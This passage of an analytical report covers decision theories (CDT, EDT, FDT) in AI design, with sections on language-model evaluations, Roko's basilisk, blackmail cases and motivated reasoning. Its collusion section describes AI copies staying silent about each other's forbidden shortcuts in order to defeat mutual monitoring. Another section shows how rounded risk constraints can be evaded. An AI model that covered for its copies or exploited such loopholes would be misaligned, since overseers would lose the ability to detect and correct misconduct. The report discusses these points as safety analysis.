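She would make a mistake if she let the danger lower that number. Suppose the loss of 100 leads her to report 0.5 instead. Later she considers a small trial that would gain 10 if the theory is correct and lose 20 if it isn't. At 0.8 the trial is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, but at 0.5 it seems to be worth −5, so she turns down a good trial because of a danger it doesn't involve. She would also be counting the danger twice in the original decision, once in the probability and once in the size of the loss.

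Richard Jeffrey, who later gave EDT its best-known formulation, thought that scientists could avoid Rudner's problem by reporting probabilities and letting others decide how to act on them. Douglas and others reply that scientists make risky judgements before they have a probability to report, for example when they classify an unclear result. Someone assessing a decision theory also has to make such judgements, such as what the simulated agent in Bomb sees. But a developer can follow most of Jeffrey's advice by writing down her confidence in the theory before she considers what to build.

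The example assumes that harm results only if the theory is false, and that assumption is often wrong. Suppose the developer is certain that the theory is correct but thinks there is a 10% chance that she has given the machine bad goals, which would cause a loss of 100. Building it is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. More evidence for the theory can't remove this danger, and a correct decision theory might make a machine with bad goals better at achieving them.

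### Hedging between theories

A developer could also build a machine that is uncertain which decision theory is correct. It could hedge as MacAskill suggests, weighting each theory's valuation of an act by the probability that the theory is correct.

CDT and EDT can use the same utilities, which makes them easier to combine than two moral theories that measure value in different units. But combining them can give a lot of influence to a theory to which the machine assigns a very low probability.

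Suppose an AI gives CDT a probability of 95% and EDT 5%. It is one of 1,001 copies, each of which can pay 1 point to give every other copy 0.01 points. Under CDT, paying is worth −1, because it doesn't affect what the others do. Under EDT, it is worth 1,000 × 0.01 − 1 = 9, because the other copies will make the same choice. Weighting these values by probability, the AI values paying at 0.05 × 9 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.5, so it refuses. With 10,001 copies, paying is worth 99 under EDT, and the weighted value is 0.05 × 99 − 0.95 × 1 = 4, so the AI pays.

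A hedging AI that runs in enough copies will therefore cooperate with them almost as reliably as an AI that follows EDT. The AI's low confidence in EDT does little to help a developer who wants to prevent such cooperation. She could have the AI act only on the theory it thinks most probable, but then a change in its confidence in EDT from 49% to 51% could reverse its behaviour. One can also be uncertain about which way of hedging is correct, and no weighting of this kind resolves that uncertainty.

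### Three dangers

Some objections to CDT and EDT involve cases in which agents who follow the theory predictably lose money. This is a practical danger for an AI, because anyone with a copy of its code could act as the seller with two boxes or the termite predictor. A developer should fix this vulnerability even if she thinks the losing choices are rational.

An AI can also be dangerous because nobody can tell what it will do. FDT requires the AI to know which other things run its algorithm, and MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about which things do. His example is a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if they use it as we do. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm depends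 on how we choose to read the predictor's outputs.

MacAskill also imagines a series of cases that starts with a lesion and gradually makes it more complicated until it is a full predictor. Somewhere in the series, FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one because of a tiny physical change. Demski replied to such worries that other theories have similar problems, since EDT has trouble with programs that can prove too much about their own actions. If so, the problems may not favour one theory over another, but they are still a reason not to install any of these theories in a machine until someone has solved the problems.

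The danger that most clearly depends on which theory an AI follows is collusion. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that several proposals for AI safety use multiple AIs to police one another. Suppose two copies of an AI have each taken a forbidden shortcut, and each may report the other or stay silent:

| | Other stays silent | Other reports |
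|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | −1 |
| Report | 2 | 0 |

The numbers are the points that the copy choosing the row receives. The developers want reports, and CDT recommends reporting because a copy gets more points that way whatever the other copy does. EDT and FDT recommend silence because exact copies will make the same choice, so each gets 1 point if it stays silent and 0 if it reports. The copies don't need to communicate to make the same choice.

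However, people often want AIs to cooperate. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AIs that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a level of quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower choice. Each AI's utility is the quality of the service, plus 4 points if it made the lower choice or 2 points if they chose the same level. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by choosing 6 instead. The other would then have the same reason to go lower, and so on down to 0. The AIs' goals are almost exactly ours, yet standard game theory predicts the worst possible service. Exact copies that followed EDT would both choose 7.

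Conitzer and Oesterheld add that we want AIs to compete in some settings, such as when they set prices for rival firms. So the danger of collusion is a reason not to use copies of an AI to monitor each other, but it isn't a general objection to building AIs that cooperate with their copies.

### How language models choose

Language models pick up decision-making tendencies from training, not from a formula that someone installs, and researchers then try to measure those tendencies. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test whether a model knows what CDT or EDT recommends, and others ask what the model itself would choose. Models that knew the theories better tended to favor EDT.

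Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Agreement with EDT also rose when the models spent more computation on each answer. But the models may be leaning towards FDT, which gives the same answer as EDT to most of the questions. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer and CDT a different one, and it always chose the answer FDT and EDT shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT and EDT a different one, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends, so these counts rely on the model's own reading of the theory, and recognising a test may have influenced the model.

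Some of the questions also measure something other than decision theory. The researcher Emery Cooper gives the example of a question in which an assistant notices that a program will train an AI to act more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The scoring counts this as the CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT could also say no.

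In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied models' choices in games instead of their opinions. They tested nine models, none among the strongest of late 2026, in five games, including a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

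Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was selfish. They often argued that similar players would choose alike, and rarely that they should help the group. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under those assumptions and the payoffs in the table above, cooperating at a score of s has an expected payoff of s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−1), and defecting has a payoff of 0, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. If a model instead assumes that the other player will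 otherwise do the opposite, cooperating is better only when s is above 75%.

Kundu and colleagues then told the models where the score came from. Some scores supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Relying on such scores is a mistake under both EDT and CDT, because they are not evidence of how another player will choose. Someone could also manipulate models that do this with a false claim of similarity. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users or other people.

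Training can push models the other way. The LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment with the model Kimi K2.6 and the same payoffs as in the table. The researchers had the model answer each of 32 prompts 16 times, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperating answer is paired with seven cooperating and eight defecting answers, and averages (7 − 8) / 15 ≈ −0.07. Each defecting answer is paired with eight cooperating and seven defecting answers, and averages 16 / 15 ≈ 1.07. The training therefore favours defection, although a group that always cooperated would score higher than one that always defected.

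After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory when asked directly. On the 130 questions about attitudes in the 2024 set, 24 answers switched from favouring EDT to favouring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. None of Kimi's answers called cooperating with a twin irrational before training, but 18 out of 20 did afterwards. The researchers chose the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

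The experiment is also a reason not to treat models' opinions as evidence about which theory is correct. A short course of training on games changed Kimi's view without giving it any new argument. The same post reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100, but they may not have reached this view independently, since they may have read many of the same arguments.

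### Absolute constraints

Developers who fear a few terrible acts could forbid those acts without changing the AI's decision theory. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) argues for training AIs with absolute constraints, which rule out certain acts however much good they might do. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people. Its makers might really want this if they knew what it knew, or its goals might be wrong. If we initially gave the first possibility a chance of one in a million and the second one in a hundred, bad goals are now 10,000 times as likely an explanation. The constraint is therefore worth having even if no act is absolutely wrong.

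Barrington compares constraining an AI's behavior with giving it a false belief, for example that a small number of humans is worth more than any number of happier artificial beings. An intelligent system might discover that the belief is false, or draw other dangerous conclusions from it. A constraint limits what the AI does without misleading it. Developers could likewise forbid an AI to conceal a copy's misconduct, and they would not need to train it to believe that evidential decision theory is false.

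Nearly every act carries some risk of killing someone, so a constraint also needs a rule about risk. In Barrington's model, the AI estimates the expected seriousness of each act's violations of its duties, rounds the estimates, and compares them. It considers other benefits only to break ties. Suppose it rounds expected killings to the nearest 0.01. If a drive has a one in a million chance of killing someone, the expected number of killings rounds to zero, so the AI may drive. But an act with the same chance of killing a billion people has 1,000 expected killings, so the AI may not do it if a harmless alternative exists.

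Rounding creates a loophole, because an AI could take 200 separate risks of 0.004 each, all of which round to zero, although the expected toll is 0.8 deaths. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as an agent's past risks add up. Developers must also describe the forbidden acts well enough that the AI can't find an equally bad act that the description omits.

Constraints don't entirely remove the need to choose a decision theory. Imagine a version of Bomb in which taking Left would kill a bystander, and the predictor predicts what the AI would do if it saw the bomb. Before the AI looks, it would expect a policy of taking Left to cause 10^-24 deaths, which is effectively zero. An updateless AI that applied its constraint to policies would therefore take Left to save $100, even when it could see the bomb. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it apply the constraint to each act,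 using everything it knows at the time.

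## What people mean when they call an implication dangerous

An AI that would kill a bystander to save $100 is obviously dangerous. But people also call a decision theory dangerous because following it can mean choosing to burn, because a swindler could take its followers' money, or because they think merely believing it harms people. Some of these complaints are evidence that the theory is false, while others are only reasons to keep it out of a machine or to explain it carefully.

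### Four kinds of danger

| Danger | Evidence against the theory? | Reason not to build it into an AI? | Reason for care in publishing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following it harms the agent | only if she does worse by her own goals | yes, if the AI may face such cases | yes, if people will act on it |
| Following it harms other people | no | yes | yes, if it would help someone do the harm |
| It lets others exploit the agent | sometimes | yes | yes, if it would show swindlers how |
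| Believing it or hearing of it harms people | no | no | yes |

A decision theory advises an agent based on her own goals. A parent who runs into a burning house for her child may be badly burned, but her choice is rational if she cares more about the child than about her injuries. A critic therefore has to show that the agent does worse by her own goals, not just that she suffers. In Bomb, the two sides disagree about whether to judge this before or after she sees the bomb.

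Harm to other people doesn't show that a decision theory is wrong, because the theory doesn't choose the agent's goals. A poisoner who follows the correct theory will poison more successfully, but the fault lies in what she wants. Likewise, the risk that copies of an AI will cover for each other doesn't show that cooperating with a copy is irrational. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* goes further, saying that decision theory isn't about how to program an AI at all. One reader reasonably complained that this wins the argument by definition. A critic of FDT doesn't need such a strong claim, because decision theory can guide the design of AI even if harm to bystanders is no evidence against it.

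Exploitation can count against a theory when the agent loses by their own standards and could have avoided the loss. For example, a follower of CDT may pay a seller 20 cents to cancel a sale they could simply refuse. If a thief robs only EDT followers, that isn't evidence against EDT. A developer would still want to know about both the seller and the thief.

Harm from belief is the meaning of "dangerous" that is easiest to confuse with falsehood. In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm. Anyone who calls a theory an information hazard in this sense concedes that it is true. False ideas can hurt people too, and true information can do harm by combining with a false belief, which Bostrom calls an "ideological hazard". In his example, Bob believes that he must do whatever a certain scripture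 says, but doesn't know that it tells people to drink sea water. Telling him what it says may make him ill.

### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that raised several of these dangers at once. It combined Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, with his idea that an ideal AI would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if their values could develop and improve.

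LessWrong's page on the argument explains it with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives now and has the source code of Bob, a program that will run in the future. The code makes Bob do things she likes if she leaves Bob a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice can read this threat, so it may influence her before Bob exists. If Bob followed CDT, the code would contain no such threat, because Alice will have decided by the time Bob runs, and punishing her then would achieve nothing. But a program that follows TDT or UDT can treat Alice's accurate model of it as another instance of its own reasoning, and may then count her gift as a result of its policy.

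Roko applied this to a future AI. One can set out the argument as follows:

1. An AI that pursued humanity's ideal goals would want people to have brought it about as early and as reliably as possible.
2. Some people today can predict whether such an AI would punish them for not helping.
3. They would help more if they predicted punishment.
4. An AI that followed TDT or UDT would therefore carry out the punishment, even though it could no longer change what anyone had done.
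5. So an AI with these goals and this decision theory might punish people who knew about threats to humanity's survival and gave less than all their disposable income to reduce them.

Roko added that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about the argument, because they would be better at modelling the AI. Readers named the argument "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

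Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI, but many later accounts present the argument as an appeal for donations. Rob Bensinger pointed out this mistake in 2015 in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. When another user objected that threats of torture would bring the developers an angry mob and no extra money, Roko agreed and claimed to be "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Roko wanted to give the AI different goals so that it couldn't threaten the people trying to help.

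Bensinger attributes the confusion to people mistaking "P implies Q" for "P, therefore Q". Someone who says that a design implies torture may be arguing against the design. Critics of a decision theory reason the same way when they reject it because it recommends something absurd. But Roko used the decision theory as a premise for rejecting a design, so the original argument wasn't an objection to TDT or UDT.

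### Why the argument doesn't refute the theory

A critic could object to UDT from the victim's side. If UDT recommends that Alice hand over her money because of a threat from a program that doesn't yet exist, UDT's followers seem easy to exploit. According to LessWrong's page, this would matter, since a theory whose followers give in to blackmail is probably not the best one. But the critic still has to show that UDT recommends giving in.

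Some invented figures show why this is difficult. Suppose Alice loses 100 by giving the gift and Bob gains 100, but if she is punished, she loses 10,000 and Bob loses 1.

| | Bob punishes if she gives nothing | Bob never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives in to threats | Alice −100, Bob +100 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
| Alice ignores threats | Alice −10,000, Bob −1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Bob's policy depends on how Alice responds to threats, threatening her benefits him only if she gives in. She then loses nothing if her policy is to ignore threats, and 100 if it is to give in. UDT compares policies, so it recommends ignoring the threat. Roko's argument reaches a different result because it holds Bob's policy fixed and lets Alice adapt to it.

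Nobody has shown in general whose policy should stay fixed, which weakens this reply. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky said it was obvious that one should accept beneficial trades with distant agents and ignore their blackmail, but admitted that a formal proof would need a better version of TDT. According to LessWrong's page, nobody has formally shown that such theories give in to blackmail, or worked out in general how to rule it out. Their resistance to blackmail is plausible but unproved.

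Yudkowsky has since suggested how a sensible agent might respond to threats without always refusing. Suppose two people can share $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. If the other thinks $5 is fair, she can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first person then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5. By the same reasoning, Alice can give in at most once in 101 times, because at that rate Bob's average gain from threatening her is (1/101) × 100 − (100/101) × 1 = 0.

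The argument also works only if Alice knows far more about Bob than anyone knows about a future AI. In 2014 Yudkowsky explained that the best outcome for a blackmailing AI is that people believe its threat and it never has to carry it out. In the example, Bob would get the 100 and keep the 1. Bob has a reason to follow through only if Alice knows Bob's program well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way, even on purpose.

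This reply is stronger than the appeal to an unproved theorem. People who imagine a vengeful AI don't have its code, so what they imagine doesn't depend on whether the real AI would punish anyone. The AI would therefore gain nothing by punishing them, even by UDT's standards.

LessWrong's page notes that an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise against its own interests can also bind itself to carry out a threat against them. An AI that could show people its code might still threaten those who were likely to give in. This is a reason for developers to be careful about the AI's goals, and Yudkowsky argued that torture and blackmail are contrary to human values. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as saying that if some design had been likely to torture people, "I would just build a different AI instead". So Yudkowsky and Roko agreed about what to do with such a design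 but disagreed about whether the proposed one would behave that way.

### How people read the deletion

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in an angry comment, deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. Roko had mentioned that someone had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky wrote in the comment that he wanted to spare others. He also thought that people who imagined a blackmailing AI in enough detail might give it a motive to carry out its threats, although he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so.

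Yudkowsky later wrote that Roko's own scenario had never seemed possible, but that somebody might have modified it into one that worked. Since readers had nothing to gain from the idea, its probability of being true didn't matter. If publishing an idea has no benefit and deleting it has no downside, even a tiny chance of harm gives deletion the higher expected value.

Both assumptions were doubtful. The ban made the idea famous and gave LessWrong's users little chance to explain why they rejected the argument. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He adds that the best response to an information hazard is often to act as though it didn't exist. When the danger comes from having only part of the information, as with some ideological hazards, it may be better to provide more.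 Roko's argument seems to be such a case, because someone frightened by it would have benefited from hearing the replies.

Outsiders took the ban as a sign that people on LessWrong believed the argument. A few months after the deletion, an editor at RationalWiki wrote that they did. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* reported that at least some of them did, and warned that the basilisk was dangerous to anyone committed to TDT. Bensinger replied that most of the users who commented on Roko's post had rejected the argument, and that no account had given an example of anyone using it to raise money. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* said that by 2020 the basilisk had become a joke at LessWrong's expense, and that it was unclear how seriously people had taken the idea.

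Outsiders had some reason to infer from the deletion that Yudkowsky and other users believed Roko's argument. Yudkowsky's first comment described the post as potentially increasing an AI's motive for blackmail, and he later regretted not making clear that he wasn't endorsing Roko's scenario. But a moderator who didn't believe the argument might also have deleted the post because it seemed upsetting and useless, so the deletion was weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed and even weaker evidence of what thousands of other users believed.

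### Mechanical blackmail

Roko's critics say that a good decision theory ignores blackmail. Others think that ignoring blackmail is what makes FDT dangerous. Their argument starts from mechanical blackmail, a case Yudkowsky and Soares use to show FDT's advantages.

A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

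CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who predicts refusal won't start the program. If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, and e is the chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, the average costs are:

- Always pay: $1,000
- Always refuse: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is cheaper than paying when e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so a follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the letter. At 0.11%, it costs $1,100, so she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second figure as 0.011%, apparently by mistake, since refusing would then cost only $110.) The case has the same structure as Schwarz's demand for $1, but the blackmailer doesn't need to be nearly as accurate.

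Yudkowsky and Soares call such conclusions "odd". They allow that enough oddness might be evidence that FDT's idea of rationality differs from what people ordinarily mean by it, and that FDT will therefore do badly in some fair test nobody has thought of. The oddness would then bear on whether the theory is true. They reply that FDT seems less odd if a good decision must account for everything that depends on the agent's algorithm.

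### The fatal version

The LessWrong post *Quantum suicide, decision theory and the multiverse* describes a version with higher stakes, in which the blackmailer casts a curse that will kill both her and the agent unless the agent sends $1,000. As before, she casts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The post argues that an FDT follower who receives the letter will refuse to pay and die for the sake of a policy that can no longer benefit her.

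One reply is that she could never receive the letter, since a perfect predictor would know she was going to refuse. The writer notices this but regards it as part of the problem, because the letter has arrived by stipulation. A case can't have contradictory stipulations, though, so the original version is no evidence against FDT.

As with Bomb, the critic can repair the example by giving the predictor a small error rate, e. If the agent values her life at $10 million, refusing is the better policy only if e is below $1,000 / $10,000,000, or one in 10,000. The threshold was one in 1,000 when only money was at risk, so raising the stakes makes an FDT agent pay at lower error rates than before.

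No human blackmailer is likely to be that accurate. Suppose she predicts correctly for 90% of payers and 90% of refusers. A policy of paying costs 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 on average, and a policy of refusing costs 0.1 × $10,000,000 = $1,000,000, so FDT recommends paying. It also recommends paying a reckless blackmailer who threatens everyone without making any prediction, because refusing wouldn't have prevented her threat. An agent who receives such a letter in real life should strongly suspect that the blackmailer is reckless, because a careful blackmailer who valued her own life at $10 million would risk it for $1,000 only if she were more than 99.99% sure of being paid.

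Another reader defended refusing the blackmailer as a commitment that benefits a person before any letter arrives, whether they make it with a physical device, by hypnosis or by adopting FDT. They can't plan to break the commitment when the letter comes, because the blackmailer would predict that too.

The writer accepted this and replied that real people get hurt this way, by feeling bound to a choice that has become terrible for them. So the two sides disagree about the same thing in the repaired version as in Bomb, and someone who has already lowered her confidence in FDT because of Bomb has little reason to lower it again because of the curse.

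### Harm to people who believe the theory

*Quantum suicide, decision theory and the multiverse* also claims that taking FDT too seriously has led several people to their deaths. Readers asked who these people were and how anyone could know that FDT was responsible, when other things might have been going badly wrong in their lives. The claim rests on the assertion of the writer, who declined to name the people in public and conceded that FDT might not have been the only cause, but maintained that it had made matters worse.

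Even if it were true, it would not show that FDT recommends what these people did. The post describes the frame of mind of someone who thinks she is acting across many worlds at once and feels obliged to refuse every threat, whatever happens to her in this one. As a reader pointed out, FDT's calculation doesn't require other worlds to exist. The calculation must also use realistic probabilities, and with those FDT recommends paying an ordinary, fallible blackmailer to stay alive. The writer partly agreed, saying that people come to act as if the perfect predictors of thought experiments were typical of the real world.

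If people tend to misapply FDT in this way, it is a poor decision procedure for them, though in MacAskill's terms it could still be the correct criterion of rightness. The tendency would also be a reason to explain the theory differently. For instance, every example in which FDT recommends refusing to pay could include the error rate at which it would recommend paying. Someone in distress over these ideas needs support from people she trusts, whether or not the theory is true.

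## When rejecting a theory is motivated reasoning

People who fear a decision theory have a motive to reject it whether or not it is true, and so do people whose reputation or product depends on its being false. Psychologists call reasoning influenced by such motives "motivated reasoning". A critic who rejects a theory because it recommends something disturbing may be reasoning this way or may have found a good objection, and the written argument can be the same in both cases.

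### How wishes influence reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. Most psychologists use "motivated reasoning" only for reasoning driven by directional goals.

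According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to construct a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't find one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. The bias enters when they search their memories for support. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures, and then work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. Everything she recalls may be true, but she doesn't notice that if she had wanted to believe the opposite, she would have recalled other things and might have justified that instead.

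Philosophers have many respectable principles to choose from, and many of these conflict, so they can pick one that supports the conclusion they want. A critic who wants FDT to be false can cite the principle that an agent should act on what she has observed, while a defender can cite the principle that an agent should follow the plan that looked best beforehand.

The evidence for selective memory is fairly weak. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that the effect is small on average and varies widely between studies. The evidence is clearer that people evaluate information more favourably when it suits them. They may accept welcome information quickly but examine unwelcome information until they find a fault in it. This seems to happen most when the information is ambiguous, which is a particular problem for decision theory because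 many of its cases leave out important details and FDT itself is incomplete. A critic and a defender can each fill the gaps as they prefer.

### A model in which people choose their beliefs

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes a mathematical model of how motives could have this effect. The model has two unconscious stages. In the first, a person estimates how probable a hypothesis is, using Bayes' rule. In the second, she works out the expected value of accepting it:

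V(accept) = P(true) × V(accept if true) + P(false) × V(accept if false)

In Rigoli's example, a person unconsciously gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that the climate is changing dramatically. Accepting this hypothesis is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. She values the alternative in the same way, and consciously believes whichever hypothesis has the higher value. If accepting the alternative is worth only 2, she sincerely believes that the climate is changing dramatically, even though her unconscious estimate was 20%.

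Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the reward for believing is infinite if God exists. Pascal was advising people what to believe, whereas Rigoli suggests that people already form beliefs in roughly this way without knowing it.

Suppose an AI developer unconsciously gives a decision theory a probability of 0.7. Being right about it is worth 10 to her and being wrong is worth 0. Accepting the theory would also cost her 6, true or not, because her company would have to redesign its product. Then:

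- Accept the theory: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 6 = 1
- Reject the theory: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

So she comes to believe the theory is false. If being right were worth 30 to her, accepting the theory would be worth 15 and rejecting it 9, so she would believe it. In the model, a strong enough wish to be accurate outweighs the other motive.

In this model, merely wishing that the theory were false doesn't change what the developer believes. If she would be happier in a world where it was false, she would get that benefit whichever belief she held, so it gives her no reason to prefer one belief over the other. Only the consequences of holding the belief matter. Rigoli supports this with a 2009 experiment in which participants read about a child who often ate apples in an orchard where some of the apples were deadly. They judged a poisoning more probable if the father could build a fence after hearing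 their estimate than if he could do nothing. By analogy, a safety researcher whose opinion decides whether a company uses a theory might overestimate the chance that it is false, because a mistaken approval would be so harmful. Douglas warned against this error in discussing inductive risk.

The experiment doesn't settle whether motives change beliefs. Participants may have reported a higher figure than they believed because they wanted the father to build the fence. Rigoli offers the model to make the idea precise, and acknowledges that psychologists still disagree about how much motives influence belief.

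### Appeals to consequences and arguments by reductio

Motivated reasoning is a mental process, whereas an appeal to consequences is a fault in an argument that even an unbiased person can commit. The reference site Fallacy Files describes the negative form of this fallacy as inferring that a claim is false because the claim, or belief in it, has bad consequences that are irrelevant to its truth. The site's example of the positive form comes from a creationist who recommends belief in special creation partly because it has a good influence on mankind.

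A reductio ad absurdum refutes a claim by showing that it implies something untenable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* distinguishes three kinds, according to whether the claim implies a contradiction, a falsehood, or something merely implausible. Most case-based objections to decision theories show only that a theory implies something implausible. Such objections are legitimate but weaker than deriving a contradiction, because a defender can accept an implausible result.

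It is easy to confuse the two kinds of argument, because "consequence" can mean either what a theory implies or what happens when people believe it. Compare three arguments against FDT:

- FDT implies that it can be rational to burn to death to save $100. That is not rational, so FDT is false.
- People who believe FDT may refuse to pay a blackmailer and die, so FDT is false.
- If FDT were true, we might have to worry about threats from future AIs. That would be unbearable, so FDT is false.

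The first argument is a reductio, and its strength depends on the support for its second premise. The other two are appeals to consequences. *And then you are left holding the baby* defines this fallacy as an illegitimate step from a normative premise to a descriptive conclusion. That definition needs care here, because a decision theory is a normative claim, so a premise about what is rational can count against it. The last two arguments fail because the fact that a theory is harmful to believe, or unpleasant if true, is not evidence about which acts are rational.

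Defenders of FDT use an argument of a similar form when they say that loving parents would be glad to hear that their daughter follows it. They infer that the theory is true from the benefits of following it. Critics can't dismiss this just by calling it a fallacy, because people who judge theories by their results think these benefits are relevant to truth. The two sides first have to argue about whether they are.

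### Searching until a case looks absurd

Even a legitimate reductio may be weak evidence if the critic went looking for it. Suppose any new case has a 26% chance of making a theory look absurd if the theory is true, and a 37% chance if it is false. If someone with a credence of 0.50 in the theory considers one case at random, and it makes the theory look absurd, she should lower her credence to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.37) ≈ 0.41.

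Now suppose a critic invents ten independent cases and publishes only one that looks absurd. The chance that she finds at least one is:

- If the theory is true: 1 − 0.74^10 ≈ 0.95
- If the theory is false: 1 − 0.63^10 ≈ 0.99

A reader who knows how she searched should lower his credence only to:

(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49

If a critic was almost certain to find a disturbing implication whether or not the theory was true, then her finding one is almost no evidence against the theory.

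He would have learned much more from the unpublished cases. If he learned that exactly one of the ten looked absurd, he should raise his credence to about 0.75, since so few absurd cases are more likely if the theory is true. If none did, he should raise it to about 0.83, and if five did, he should lower it to about 0.28. A thorough search is useful as long as the critic reports all the results.

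A philosopher may think of a case and forget it within a minute because the theory handles it well. The same selection can happen across a whole profession, even if no individual critic is biased. If 50 people each try to embarrass a theory and only those who succeed write about it, readers will see a series of damaging cases and no record of the failed attempts. The success stories that a theory's supporters tell are selected in the same way.

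Searching hard for flaws in a theory does no harm if the critic finds a real contradiction. A true theory cannot imply a contradiction, so finding one refutes the theory however hard the critic looked. A predictable loss is nearly as strong evidence against a theory, at least for someone who already accepts that a correct theory would never lead to one.

### Six questions to ask about an objection

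The following questions are original to this report. They draw on the psychology of motivated reasoning and on the disputes over particular cases, but nobody has tested how well they detect bias.

1. Does the theory really imply the recommendation? The fault may lie in the agent's prior or goals, or in a gap in the case.
2. Is the objection about truth or about design? A danger to bystanders is a reason not to build a machine, but no reason to think the theory false.
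3. Would the same standard sink the rival theory?
4. Did the critic state the standard before finding the case?
5. Can the critic name the reason the verdict rests on?
6. Would the critic have accepted a welcome implication that followed from the theory just as clearly?

Some experiments support asking the fourth question. Kunda describes studies by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which participants were less biased if they were told, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Telling them after they had seen the evidence, but before they gave their judgements, made no difference. A critic who writes down in advance what would count against a theory has a similar advantage over one who chooses a standard after seeing the case.

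The fifth question comes from DiGiovanni's argument about verdicts and reasons in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. DiGiovanni asks philosophers to do more than remark that "one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens", meaning that one person accepts an argument's surprising conclusion while another rejects one of its premises.

People can answer the sixth question more honestly if they don't know which answer they want. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which some participants rated the methods of a fictitious study without seeing its results. A philosopher could similarly replace the outcomes in a case with letters and ask a colleague to check the derivation of the theory's recommendation. If the colleague accepts the derivation but changes their mind on learning that B means burning to death, their objection can't be to the derivation.

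A bad answer doesn't prove that a critic is biased, since it may be an honest mistake, and a clever critic may be biased and still have a good answer to every question. Hutmacher and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether people who reason better are less prone to bias or only better at defending what they already believe.

### Bomb

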